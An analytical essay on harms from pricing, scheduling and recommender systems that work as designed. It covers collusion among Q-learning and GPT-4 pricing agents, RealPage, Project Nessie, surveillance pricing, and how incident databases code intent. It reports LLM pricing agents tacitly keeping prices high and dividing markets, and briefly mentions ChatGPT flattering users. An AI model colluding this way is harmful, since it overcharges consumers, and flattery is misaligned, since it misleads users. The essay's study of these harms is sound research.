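Companies normally collude when their managers agree to keep prices up and then don't undercut each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines autonomous collusion as pricing programs arriving at prices above the competitive level although no human designed them to collude.

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They simulated a market in which firms sell similar products and repeatedly set prices. With two firms, the demand for firm 1's product, in the version that later researchers used, is

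q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and each unit costs $1. If each firm simply chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about $1.47, sell 47 units and earn $22.3. If one owner controlled both firms, each would charge about $1.92, sell 36 units and earn $33.7.

The higher price is hard to maintain because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. If one drops to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, it earns about $41 for that period, $7 more than before. But if its rival then cuts too and both end up at $1.47, each earns $11 a period less than when both charged $1.92. One period of a price war would wipe out the gain from undercutting.

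Calvano and colleagues had prices set by programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. They typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

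Critics doubted that this would matter outside the laboratory, because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) therefore repeated the experiment with language models, which are already trained. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price. The copies received past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no hint about avoiding competition.

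The researchers tried two versions of the instructions and ran each 21 times for 300 periods. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would have charged, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

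Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' plans. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices for several periods, much as the Q-learning programs did.

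The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for firms that use different pricing programs and for markets with random noise. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices. They divided up the market, again without being told to. Each could then face less competition in its own share, which raises prices much as agreeing on prices would.

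All of these markets are simulated. The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted their prices. In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they estimated that in places with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor.

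That pattern is hard to explain if the software only forecasts demand better, because a station on its own would also benefit from better forecasts. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn. The evidence is limited because Assad and colleagues inferred who had adopted the software from how prices behaved, and could not inspect the programs to see whether they punished price cuts.

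Language models have also begun to set real prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from Anthropic for building shopping and merchant agents. None of this shows that those companies' programs collude.

### Would the firm have penalized it?

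The high prices are an exploited effect rather than a side effect, even though nobody asked these programs to collude, because the high price is how the program earns its reward. The robot's owner gained by penalizing broken vases, but a firm whose program holds prices at $1.92 would lose about $11 a period by adding a penalty strong enough to bring them back to $1.47.

The firm might still add the penalty, on principle or because it fears the law. If it does, the original objective was misspecified, because the firm wanted profit within the rules of competition but specified only profit. If it would never have added one, nothing was misspecified, and the program did what the firm wanted in a way the firm hadn't thought of.

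A firm can also encourage collusion without noticing. Suppose a manager tries both of Fish and colleagues' prompts and keeps the one that earns more. That prompt leads to less competition, though she may think it is just a better prompt. The high prices are unforeseen until she understands why the prompt works. If she then keeps it, they become an accepted harm or a means to profit.

The law often doesn't cover this kind of harm. American antitrust law punishes agreements to fix prices, and two programs that separately learn to avoid a price war may not have made one. But enforcers have begun to reject ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," in a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

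### RealPage and the rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters sued the company and dozens of large landlords, alleging that they had conspired to inflate rents across the United States. The Justice Department and several states brought a separate case. The central allegation was that landlords gave RealPage private lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to competing landlords.

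If so, the landlords' programs did not have to learn to collude. A landlord who sets rents alone risks being undercut by the building across the road. That risk is smaller if the same software recommends rents for both buildings and uses data from both sets of leases. The renters are counterparties and the higher rent is the landlord's income, so the alleged conduct is the monopoly calculation with many owners instead of one.

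When rents rise in buildings that use the software, other landlords nearby can charge more, so their tenants may have paid more too. These tenants have no dealings with RealPage or its customers, so their loss is a pecuniary externality. The renters' settlement excludes them because it covers only people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 on a property with a licence for RealPage's software, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

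The settlement fund is $359,925,000, and the defendants who settled also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and according to the website, the court has not decided who is right. A federal court has since approved the agreement, Strupp (2026) reported on November 3 in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023, or about $70 a month for the average renter in a building that used such software. The fund would cover less than a tenth of that year's estimated losses. At $70 a month, a tenant who stayed for the whole settlement period would have lost almost $6,000. No court has adopted the estimate, which depends on a model of what rents would have been without the software.

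RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, announced in November 2025, includes no financial penalty but restricts the software. RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and it may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. In engineering terms, the settlement closes one path to the reward. The software can still maximize a landlord's revenue, but it can't use competitors' current private rents to do so.

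A group of states told a federal court in North Carolina that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not resolve their own antitrust claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. These agreements settle allegations without establishing that anyone fixed rents, let alone intentionally.

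Rent software can also help both landlords and tenants. A landlord who misjudges the market may leave flats empty, and software can help by lowering the rent when demand is weak. It doesn't need neighbouring landlords' private data to do this, which is a reason to restrict the data instead of banning the software.

### Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. According to the complaint, which GeekWire quotes, an Amazon program called Project Nessie identified products for which it predicted that other online stores would follow Amazon's price increases. It raised those prices and kept them up once the other stores followed. The FTC says Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit.

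Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a toy for $20, and Nessie raises Amazon's price to $22. Amazon loses sales if the rival stays at $20, but if the rival's own program matches the new price, shoppers can't get the toy for less from either seller, and Amazon can keep the increase. According to the FTC, the rival's response makes the increase profitable, and Nessie selected products where rivals were likely to respond this way. If that is right, the higher prices are an exploited effect by design, and Amazon did not need a learning program to find them by chance.

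Amazon's customers, who are its counterparties, pay $2 more for the toy. People who buy it from the rival also pay $2 more because of Amazon's decision, even if they chose to avoid Amazon. Their loss is a pecuniary externality of Amazon's pricing. It is inefficient because market power keeps the price up and some people who would have bought the toy at $20 go without.

Amazon disputes the description. Its spokesman told Search Engine Land that Nessie was meant to stop the company's price matching from producing prices "so low that they were unsustainable" (*Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*). Amazon said the project ran for a few years on a subset of products, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago.

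According to Amazon, the unsustainably low prices were the side effect and Nessie corrected them. Such prices can arise when two stores' programs match each other's discounts without regard to cost, so that a toy that costs $18 wholesale might end up selling for $15. The FTC's baseline for judging Nessie's prices is what competition would have produced, while Amazon's is the earlier prices, which it considers unsustainable. Records showing whether the affected products were selling below cost before Nessie raised their prices would help decide between the two accounts.

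The complaint also contains evidence about what Amazon knew. Insurance Journal's *New FTC Court Filing* (2023) reports the FTC's allegation that Amazon paused Nessie during Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when customers and the media were paying more attention, then ran it more widely to make up for the pause. If Amazon did make up for the pause, that suggests it regarded the higher prices as income it had missed. The pause alone is weaker evidence, because a retailer might have innocent reasons to switch off an unusual tool at its busiest time.

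According to the complaint, Nessie set prices in April 2018 for more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million. The $194 million is total sales, not the overcharge. Amazon stopped using the program in 2019. In January 2022 a senior executive, Doug Herrington, allegedly asked about using "old friend Nessie" again to raise profits.

The FTC challenged Nessie in a separate claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to the law firm BCLP. Section 5 prohibits unfair methods of competition even when competitors have no agreement, so it suits an allegation that other stores merely followed. In September 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the Section 5 claims to proceed, according to Tech Policy Press. Such a ruling assumes the allegations are true, so it did not establish what Nessie did.

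*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Chun is scheduled to try the case without a jury starting March 29, 2027, and that both sides filed their last round of pretrial answers on November 25, 2026. The trial date may move, since Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether a delay in a related California trial should push it back. The FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules have cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. That figure covers all the rules, including penalties for sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, and is not an estimate of what Nessie cost.

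### A different price for each shopper

The monopolist in the opening example charged everyone $6. If it knew more about its buyers, it could charge them different prices, which could leave them better or worse off.

| Pricing | Units sold | Firm's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 for everyone | 4 | $16 | $8 |
| $6, or $4 for those who value it at $4 to $6 | 6 | $20 | $10 |
| $6, or $8 for those who value it at $8 or more | 4 | $20 | $4 |
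| Each buyer pays the most she would pay | 8 | $32 | $0 |

The $4 discount helps two people who would otherwise go without and hurts nobody. The $8 surcharge takes $4 more from the two keenest buyers and brings in no new ones. Each raises the firm's profit to $20, so maximizing profit doesn't favor the discount over the surcharge. With perfect information, the firm sells to everyone who values the product at more than its cost. The total surplus is the same $32 as under competition, but the firm gets all of it.

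A firm can test prices on customers to learn what they will pay. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. Volunteers often saw different prices for the same item at the same store, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said that the tests were random and did not use personal data. It ended them later that month.

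A random price test doesn't personalize prices, but a shopper who buys at the higher price still pays extra, and that extra payment is counterparty harm. Whether it is also the purpose of the test depends on what the firm wants to learn. A test that helps a shop find a lower price that sells more could benefit later shoppers, while one that identifies products people will buy at any price helps it add the $8 surcharge later.

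There is less evidence of true personalization. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, writes that grocers, ride-hailing companies and airlines are thought to use it widely but that public evidence is limited. New York's City Council cited a whistleblower who said a major ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If that is true and the company chose the rule, it used their vulnerability as a means. If a learning program found the pattern by itself, the vulnerability was an exploited effect that the company might not have known about.

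Accounts of one well-known example disagree about where the price was lower. The Council also cited a report on a television in Target's app. According to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026), the television cost $499 inside a store and $599 in the car park. Smalley describes a California lawsuit over the same practice, which Target settled for $5 million in 2022, but puts the lower price in the car park. Smalley's version makes more commercial sense, because a shopper who has already walked to the shelf is less likely to go elsewhere.

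Legislators have acted without waiting for the evidence. By mid-November 2026, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland had banned personalized pricing, as had Seattle, which enacted its ban in October. New Jersey's law, signed in July, also froze new electronic shelf labels for one year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes the law as a grocery ban that covers data from store cameras and sensors as well as data collected online.

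New York's City Council passed its ban on November 12 by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. A state bill passed in June was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. The FTC had ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

These laws restrict what data the program may use, much as the RealPage settlement does, whether or not the firm meant to overcharge anyone. The New York City bill exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty programs and lower prices for students and veterans, which would protect something like the $4 price in the example. But a firm could set its list price at $8 and offer everyone except its keenest buyers a "discount" to $6. Regulators would then have to work out what the firm would have charged without the data, which is the same baseline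 problem engineers face when they penalize side effects.

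## Whether "side effect" is the wrong label when the objective works as designed

A pricing program that overcharges shoppers, or a feed that keeps teenagers awake, has usually done what its developers built it to do. Calling the harm a side effect can then sound like an excuse, as if something had gone wrong that the firm was eager to put right. The argument against the label runs as follows:

1. A harm is a side effect only if it comes from an objective that the designer would correct on learning of the harm.
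2. The firm has the objective it wants and would not correct it.
3. So the harm is not a side effect.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Different writers have supplied support for each.

The premise about correction fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not expect. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, give a reason to keep such terms narrow. They argue that if every harmful gap between intention and outcome counts as misalignment, then all technology is misaligned. Cattle farmers don't intend the methane that warms the climate, and the inventors of the combustion engine didn't intend climate change. A definition that covers these cases can't help anyone decide which AI systems are dangerous.

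They propose separating strategic misalignment from agnostic misalignment. A strategic system changes the world while maximizing its reward. In their example, a chatbot meant to make people happy discovers that less intelligent people tend to be happier, and steers its users towards a life of carelessness. An agnostic system only learns from data, and any harm develops after its release. They put Netflix's recommender in the agnostic group with the cows and the engines, because it learned from viewing records and binge viewing emerged later. They add that nobody yet knows whether binge viewing is good or bad for society.

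Raji and Dobbe (2024) support the other premise in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, where they object that safety researchers assume designers mean well. They write that the reward that benefits a system's owner is sometimes "inherently harmful to another population". The people who control a system may also knowingly set its priorities against the wellbeing of people with less influence.

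Raji and Dobbe's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest for outsiders to make Netflix's recommendations more accurate. Netflix gave contestants its customers' film ratings with the names removed, and researchers then showed how to identify people from the ratings. Customers sued in 2009, and Netflix cancelled a follow-up contest the next year. American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the contest without that legal threat. They contrast the case with screen addiction among young people, where companies faced less legal risk and had changed little. Meta's later settlement with the states fits this view, since the company agreed to limit teenagers' use only after the states had sued.

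Raji and Dobbe still accept the term "side effect" and want to extend it to harms from building a system, such as poor pay for the people who label its training data and the energy that training consumes. A reader can therefore share their view of firms and keep using the term.

### Indifference and regret

The Netflix Prize is also a good test of the premise about correction. The contest scored entries only on accuracy, so matching ratings to names had no effect on the scores. In the strict sense, the loss of privacy was a side effect whether or not Netflix minded it.

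Under the strict definition, whether a harm is a side effect depends on what the objective gives weight to, not on how the designer feels about the harm. Medicine uses the term in much the same way. A drug company that knows its pill causes nausea, and sells it anyway, still lists nausea as a side effect. Amodei and colleagues invite some confusion because they treat side effects as a kind of accident but explain them by the objective's indifference. If a firm learns of a harm that its objective ignores and leaves the program alone, the harm still results from that indifference but is no longer an accident.

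The premise also doesn't specify how much the correction may cost. The firm with the video app would protect its users' sleep if doing so were free, but might refuse if it cost $1 million. If the label depended on what the firm would correct, the lost sleep would be a side effect when the fix was cheap and something else when it was expensive, even though the same people lost sleep in both cases.

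Still, the argument often reaches the right conclusion, because many of the harms that firms decline to correct are ones that the objective exploits.

| | Firm would correct it | Firm would not correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective ignores the harm | Robot breaks its owner's vase | Robot breaks a neighbour's vase |
| Objective exploits the harm | ChatGPT flatters its users | Pricing programs avoid a price war |

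In the strict sense, both broken vases are side effects, but the flattery and the high prices are not. Under the argument, the owner's vase and the flattery count as side effects, but the neighbour's vase and the high prices do not. The argument's conclusion about the high prices is correct, but its reason is wrong, because they would be an exploited effect even if the firm were horrified by them.

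Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' distinction is close to the one between exploited and ignored effects, since a strategic system gains by changing the world. Their claim that learning from data is agnostic holds for a single round of training, but platforms train repeatedly. Lerman (2026) describes the resulting loop in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. People's behavior becomes the data that trains the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what people see, which affects what they do next. A firm that keeps the best-performing versions of its algorithm can therefore end up exploiting changes in its users.

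### Does the firm have the objective it wants?

A firm may be mistaken about which objective serves its interests. Suppose the users of a video app watch for 60 minutes a day on average, 1% of them leave each month, and nobody new joins. A new ranking formula raises viewing to 63 minutes, but 1.5% of users now leave each month. After one month, total viewing is about 4.5% higher than under the old formula, so the firm adopts the new one. By the tenth month, total viewing is lower than it would have been under the old formula, and after two years it is 7% lower.

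The firm chose this formula and its executives might defend it in public, but it is misspecified even if the firm cares only about viewing. If the formula also makes politics nastier, the firm may reduce that harm by accident when it fixes its own loss. A company that relies on short experiments could take a long time to notice the loss. The research on real platforms doesn't settle how common this is. The experiment that hid toxic posts suggests that toxicity is profitable in the short run, but it lasted six weeks, which was too short to show how toxicity affects profit over several years.

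The people inside a firm may also want different things. Some of Facebook's staff proposed correcting its treatment of reshared posts, but Zuckerberg apparently would not have approved the change if it reduced interactions too much. If a firm knows what the people with authority over the product know, it presumably also wants what they want, and by that rule Facebook had the objective it wanted.

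The argument against the label makes the label depend on who runs the firm. If a new chief executive had approved the proposal in principle and then waited six months for the engineers to carry it out, the harm in those months would have become a side effect, even though the code had not changed. The premise that a firm has the objective it wants can be true, but it is a claim about particular managers at a particular time and needs evidence about them.

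### Functional misalignment

Another response is to use a broader term that applies regardless of what the firm wants. Lerman proposes "functional misalignment" for cases where a system works as designed but there is a structural mismatch between what it optimizes and what people want, need or value.

Lerman attributes the mismatch to three mechanisms. Platforms can observe clicks but not considered judgments, so their algorithms mostly learn from quick, emotional reactions, which are also easier to predict. The training loop then amplifies small differences. Finally, when millions of people use the same system, it can produce effects, such as hostility between groups, that nobody would notice in a single recommendation.

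The best argument for her term is that the mismatch can occur without a firm that profits from it. In the MusicLab experiment, which she describes, people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs with an early lead kept gaining, and a few came to dominate. A song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality was a poor guide to its success. No one who owned the ranking earned money from mediocre songs. If the same mechanism operates in a laboratory and on a commercial platform, researchers have good reason to study the two together and use one name for both.

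Lerman offers a framework rather than new evidence, and acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health. She also defines misalignment in two ways, which lead to different conclusions when a firm is content with its system. The first definition compares what the system optimizes with what people want, need or value. By that standard, X's feed is misaligned if it serves its users badly, and a program that overcharges shoppers may be too. The second compares what the system optimizes with the human goals that its predictions "are intended to serve". By that standard, there is no mismatch if X's owners intend the predictions to serve X. Raji and Dobbe's complaint about assuming good intentions applies to this second definition. It also applies to Lerman's description of the misalignment as "functional, not intended", since a firm can know about the mismatch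 and like the results while its system performs exactly as designed.

People similarly disagree about whether a feed like X's, which amplifies posts that conflict with its users' values, is misaligned at all. Some say the feed is aligned with its owner's motives, such as profit, and that nobody should have expected anything else. Others reply that it is misaligned with human values in general, even if that was predictable. Many people who favour free markets don't believe that profit always coincides with human welfare, and they can say so without proposing a better economic system.

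Both sides can be right, because a system is aligned or misaligned relative to someone's goals. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the feed may be directly aligned with its owner but not socially aligned. People who argue over whether a system is "misaligned" without saying with whom may agree about every fact and differ only over whose goals they have in mind.

Most of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' objection to broad definitions also doesn't apply to Lerman's term. The term doesn't cover cows, because nobody optimizes methane as a measure of what people want. It would cover binge viewing only if viewers, on reflection, would rather have stopped. But it is too broad to help in choosing a remedy. An experimenter who wants the best songs to rise would accept a better ranking formula, while a company that makes money from the worse formula would need another reason to change.

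### A true label can mislead

Suppose a ride-hailing company charges higher fares in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, and a spokesman calls the gap a side effect of its pricing formula. That may well be true, because the formula can produce the gap without giving race any weight. Listeners will probably also infer that the gap surprised the company and that its engineers are working on it. Neither follows, because the company may have known for years and has no financial reason to close the gap.

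The label "side effect" can therefore mislead people about the remedy, by suggesting that the firm will fix the problem unprompted, and about blame, by suggesting that nobody knew. A critic can fairly fault the spokesman for using it this way, but that doesn't show that the label is false.

Dropping the label can mislead too. If lost sleep is not a side effect because Meta is content with its objective, an engineer might conclude that the objective is missing nothing. Yet adding a term for sleep would be one of the more obvious fixes, whether Meta chose to make it or a court ordered it. Calling lost sleep a side effect helps the engineer find what to change, even when the reason to change it has to come from someone else.

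One can avoid both mistakes by describing the ranking formula and the company's conduct separately. For example, one could say that teenagers' tiredness is a side effect of ranking by engagement, and then add that Meta's staff had measured late-night use by August 2022 and the company kept the ranking.

### How databases record intent

People who record AI harms often have to choose a single code for intent, which leaves them less room for explanation. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports and other documents about harms involving AI, and it held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced", so harm from an objective that worked as designed can qualify. Editors usually leave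 their own reading of intent out of an incident's description.

The guide offers some categories as aids to analysis. Misuse means intentionally using AI to cause or facilitate harm. Failure means that a system does something harmful contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations. A feed that maximizes engagement fits neither category neatly. It did its task of holding people's attention, but a parent could reasonably have expected it not to keep a child awake.

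Several groups have added their own codes to the database, and one set comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It codes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. Each code applies to 35% of the risks, and the intent was unclear for roughly 30%. These are shares of the risks that other writers have described, so they don't show how often firms intend harm.

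Under this definition, an accepted harm is intentional. A carmaker that expects some of its customers to die on the road would then be responsible for an intentional risk. This is the same absurd result that made "the firm knew and continued" a bad argument for intention. The longer definition on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page is less clear, because its example of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone deliberately programs to deceive or show bias. Coders may therefore classify the same accepted harm differently, depending on whether they follow the definition or the example. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply their categories reliably.

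Software has applied the MIT codes to the database, marking 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other, so it left the question of intent open for about 1% of incidents. That is surprisingly few, since news reports seldom contain good evidence of what a firm expected. The software also placed 283 incidents in a category for malicious actors and misuse, which includes scams and cyberattacks. At least 133 of the incidents marked intentional therefore fall outside that category.

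Human annotators were more cautious. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded the AI Incident Database under two schemes. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and 4 that were "deliberate or expected". That last code applies if at least one person or organization responsible for the system expected roughly the behaviour that occurred, even if others did not. They need not have expected the harm. If a feed ranks posts by engagement as its engineers planned, and nobody foresees that it will polarize people, the code is still "deliberate or expected".

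Under the same scheme, 45 incidents were specification failures, in which a system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator. A feed that harms people while giving its owner exactly what the owner wants is not a specification failure, so the category rests on an assumption much like the one about correction in the argument against the label.

Under CSET's later scheme, annotators record whether anyone developed or deployed the AI system in order to do the harm, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. If so, they also record whether the reported harm was the expected one or a different one. This identifies harms that somebody designed a system to cause, but groups unforeseen and accepted harms together under "no". According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET counts a harm to a person or other entity as AI harm if it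 can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour, so the harm need not be intended. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents.

### Unintentional by default

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a later CSET study of the same database, sorts incidents by six mechanisms. Harm by design, misuse and cyberattacks are intentional. AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm" are unintentional. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended and nobody means it to be harmful, but it does damage where a firm has deployed it.

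In one of Hoffmann's examples, an audit found that Amazon's search engine ranked products that misinformed people about vaccines above those with accurate information. She calls this an unintended side effect of algorithms meant to promote popular and relevant products. Amazon India, Coupang and Naver were accused of rigging their rankings to favour their own products over competitors', and she classifies these cases as harm by design. All of these rankings may have worked exactly as their engineers planned, so her classification depends on the alleged reason for each ranking.

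Hoffmann writes that intention is a spectrum, and that many incidents result from negligence or from reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. Outsiders generally don't know enough about how firms made their decisions to tell these apart, so she treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

That is a reasonable way to avoid unfair accusations, but it favours firms that keep their records closed. Suppose two companies know that their feeds make teenagers sleep less, and both keep running them unchanged. A lawsuit forces one to publish its internal research, while the other settles before it has to hand anything over. A coder might then call the first company's harm intentional and the second's unintentional. The share of incidents coded as intentional therefore depends partly on which companies went to trial.

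### Use and malfunction

Official definitions of AI incidents mostly leave out intent. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to certain grave harms, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under both definitions, a system can cause an incident without malfunctioning, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

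Two entries in the OECD's incident monitor illustrate the distinction, though they do not represent the organization's official views. *AI-Driven Rent Price Fixing Sparks DOJ Lawsuit Against Major Landlords* (OECD, 2025) lists RealPage for the "actual use" of a pricing system in an anticompetitive scheme. *AI System Failures Cause Major Losses for Starbucks and Pizza Hut* (OECD, 2026) instead refers to a malfunction. A Pizza Hut franchisee sued over a kitchen and delivery system that it blamed for late deliveries, cold food and more than $100 million in losses at 111 restaurants.

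The label "use" rightly allows for harm from a system that works as designed. But it doesn't distinguish between a landlord who doesn't know why the software recommends a higher rent, one who suspects the reason but keeps using the software, and one who signed up in order to stop competing.

Calling a failure a malfunction does not show that the firm was innocent either. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe point out that cars in public testing were "*expected* to fail" from time to time, which is why a human operator sat inside, but this operator was looking at a phone. Investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture and found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Although the software malfunctioned, Uber had also left a foreseeable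 risk in place.

Suppose a system works as designed. The schemes would then treat the harm it causes as follows:

| Scheme | Unforeseen harm | Accepted harm | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Unintentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| CSET, first scheme | Deliberate or expected | Deliberate or expected | Deliberate or expected |
| CSET, later scheme | Not designed to harm | Not designed to harm | Designed to harm |
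| Hoffmann | Unintentional | Unintentional, unless evidence shows otherwise | Intentional |
| OECD | Use | Use | Use |

None of them gives all three kinds of harm a separate code. Critch and Russell's decision tree comes closer because it has a category for harms that creators anticipate and allow.

### Four codes for one work schedule

In 2014 Starbucks used scheduling software from Kronos, which assigned shifts based on how busy it predicted each store would be. Workers' hours changed from week to week, often at short notice. That August, the *New York Times* reported on Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old barista and single mother in San Diego who had to arrange her life around the schedule.

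Four sets of coders have classified the case. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Kronos Scheduling Algorithm Allegedly Caused Financial Issues for Starbucks Employees*, includes the CSET and MIT codes. AVID, another database of problems with AI systems, has its own entry.

| Source of the code | Code |
|---|---|
| CSET, first scheme | Intent unclear |
| MIT codes, applied by software | Intentional, with AI as the main cause |
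| Hoffmann | Unintentional integration harm |
| AVID | Performance risk |

Most of these codes are defensible because each fits a different part of the harm. The program saved money by changing workers' hours to match staff to customers, and a store that kept everyone's hours fixed would have lost much of the saving. The changing hours were therefore an exploited effect, and Starbucks must have expected them, which supports the MIT code.

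The missed sleep and unpaid bills that followed, by contrast, were side effects in the strict sense, because Starbucks would have saved just as much if every barista had had free childcare and money in the bank. Hoffmann is probably right that Starbucks did not adopt the software to cause them. The baristas were counterparties because they worked for Starbucks, while their children were outsiders. AVID's code fits least well, since nothing suggests that the software performed badly at its task.

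A single code for the whole incident also can't record how Starbucks's knowledge changed over time. In 2015, shortly before a later *Times* article was due, an executive's memo urged store managers to "go the extra mile" to improve schedules, so someone senior knew of the problem by then. A national survey of Starbucks workers that year concluded that the company was not keeping its commitment to predictable schedules, though the publisher was an advocacy group. In 2016 Starbucks said its practices had improved. By 2015, any hardship that the company could have prevented but didn't was an accepted harm. Hardship in early 2014 may have been unforeseen, or the company may have known about it from complaints that never reached a newspaper.

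### What a coder would need to see

To classify the Starbucks case with confidence, a coder would need to know the program's objective, including whether it gave any weight to stable hours. The coder would also need dated complaints and the names of the managers who received them, which would show when the company learned of the hardship. To tell an accepted harm from an intended one, the coder would need to know what alternatives Starbucks considered and what they would have cost.

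Suppose scheduling by predicted traffic saves a store $100 a week, and would still save $80 if workers received their schedules two weeks in advance. A manager who knows that short notice causes workers hardship, but refuses to give more notice in order to keep the other $20, accepts that hardship. The $20 comes from being able to call workers in or send them home at the last minute, so the manager is also using their uncertainty about their hours as a means of saving money.

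Few incident reports contain anything like this. One barista in Atlanta said her manager blamed the scheduling software for her erratic hours. Her account is evidence of what the manager said, but not of whether the manager could have changed the schedule. Someone classifying the incident who records AI as the main cause may be repeating the manager's excuse.

The RealPage case presents the same problem with more at stake. In the AI Incident Database's *RealPage Algorithm Allegedly Inflates Rents and Reduces Competition in Housing Market*, the case is again automatically coded "intentional", with AI as the main cause, though the settlements left intent open. To support the "intentional" code, a coder would want messages between landlords, or design documents showing that RealPage expected the software to raise rents by weakening competition. Evidence that RealPage expected higher revenue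 would not be enough, because better demand forecasts could also raise revenue.

Atherton and McGregor have a sensible rule for the written part of such a record. If a case settles without an admission, editors should keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged, and if a court finds a violation, they should state the finding directly. But the intent code has no equivalent of "allegedly", so a reader who searches the database for intentional harms will find RealPage beside scams whose perpetrators plainly meant to steal.

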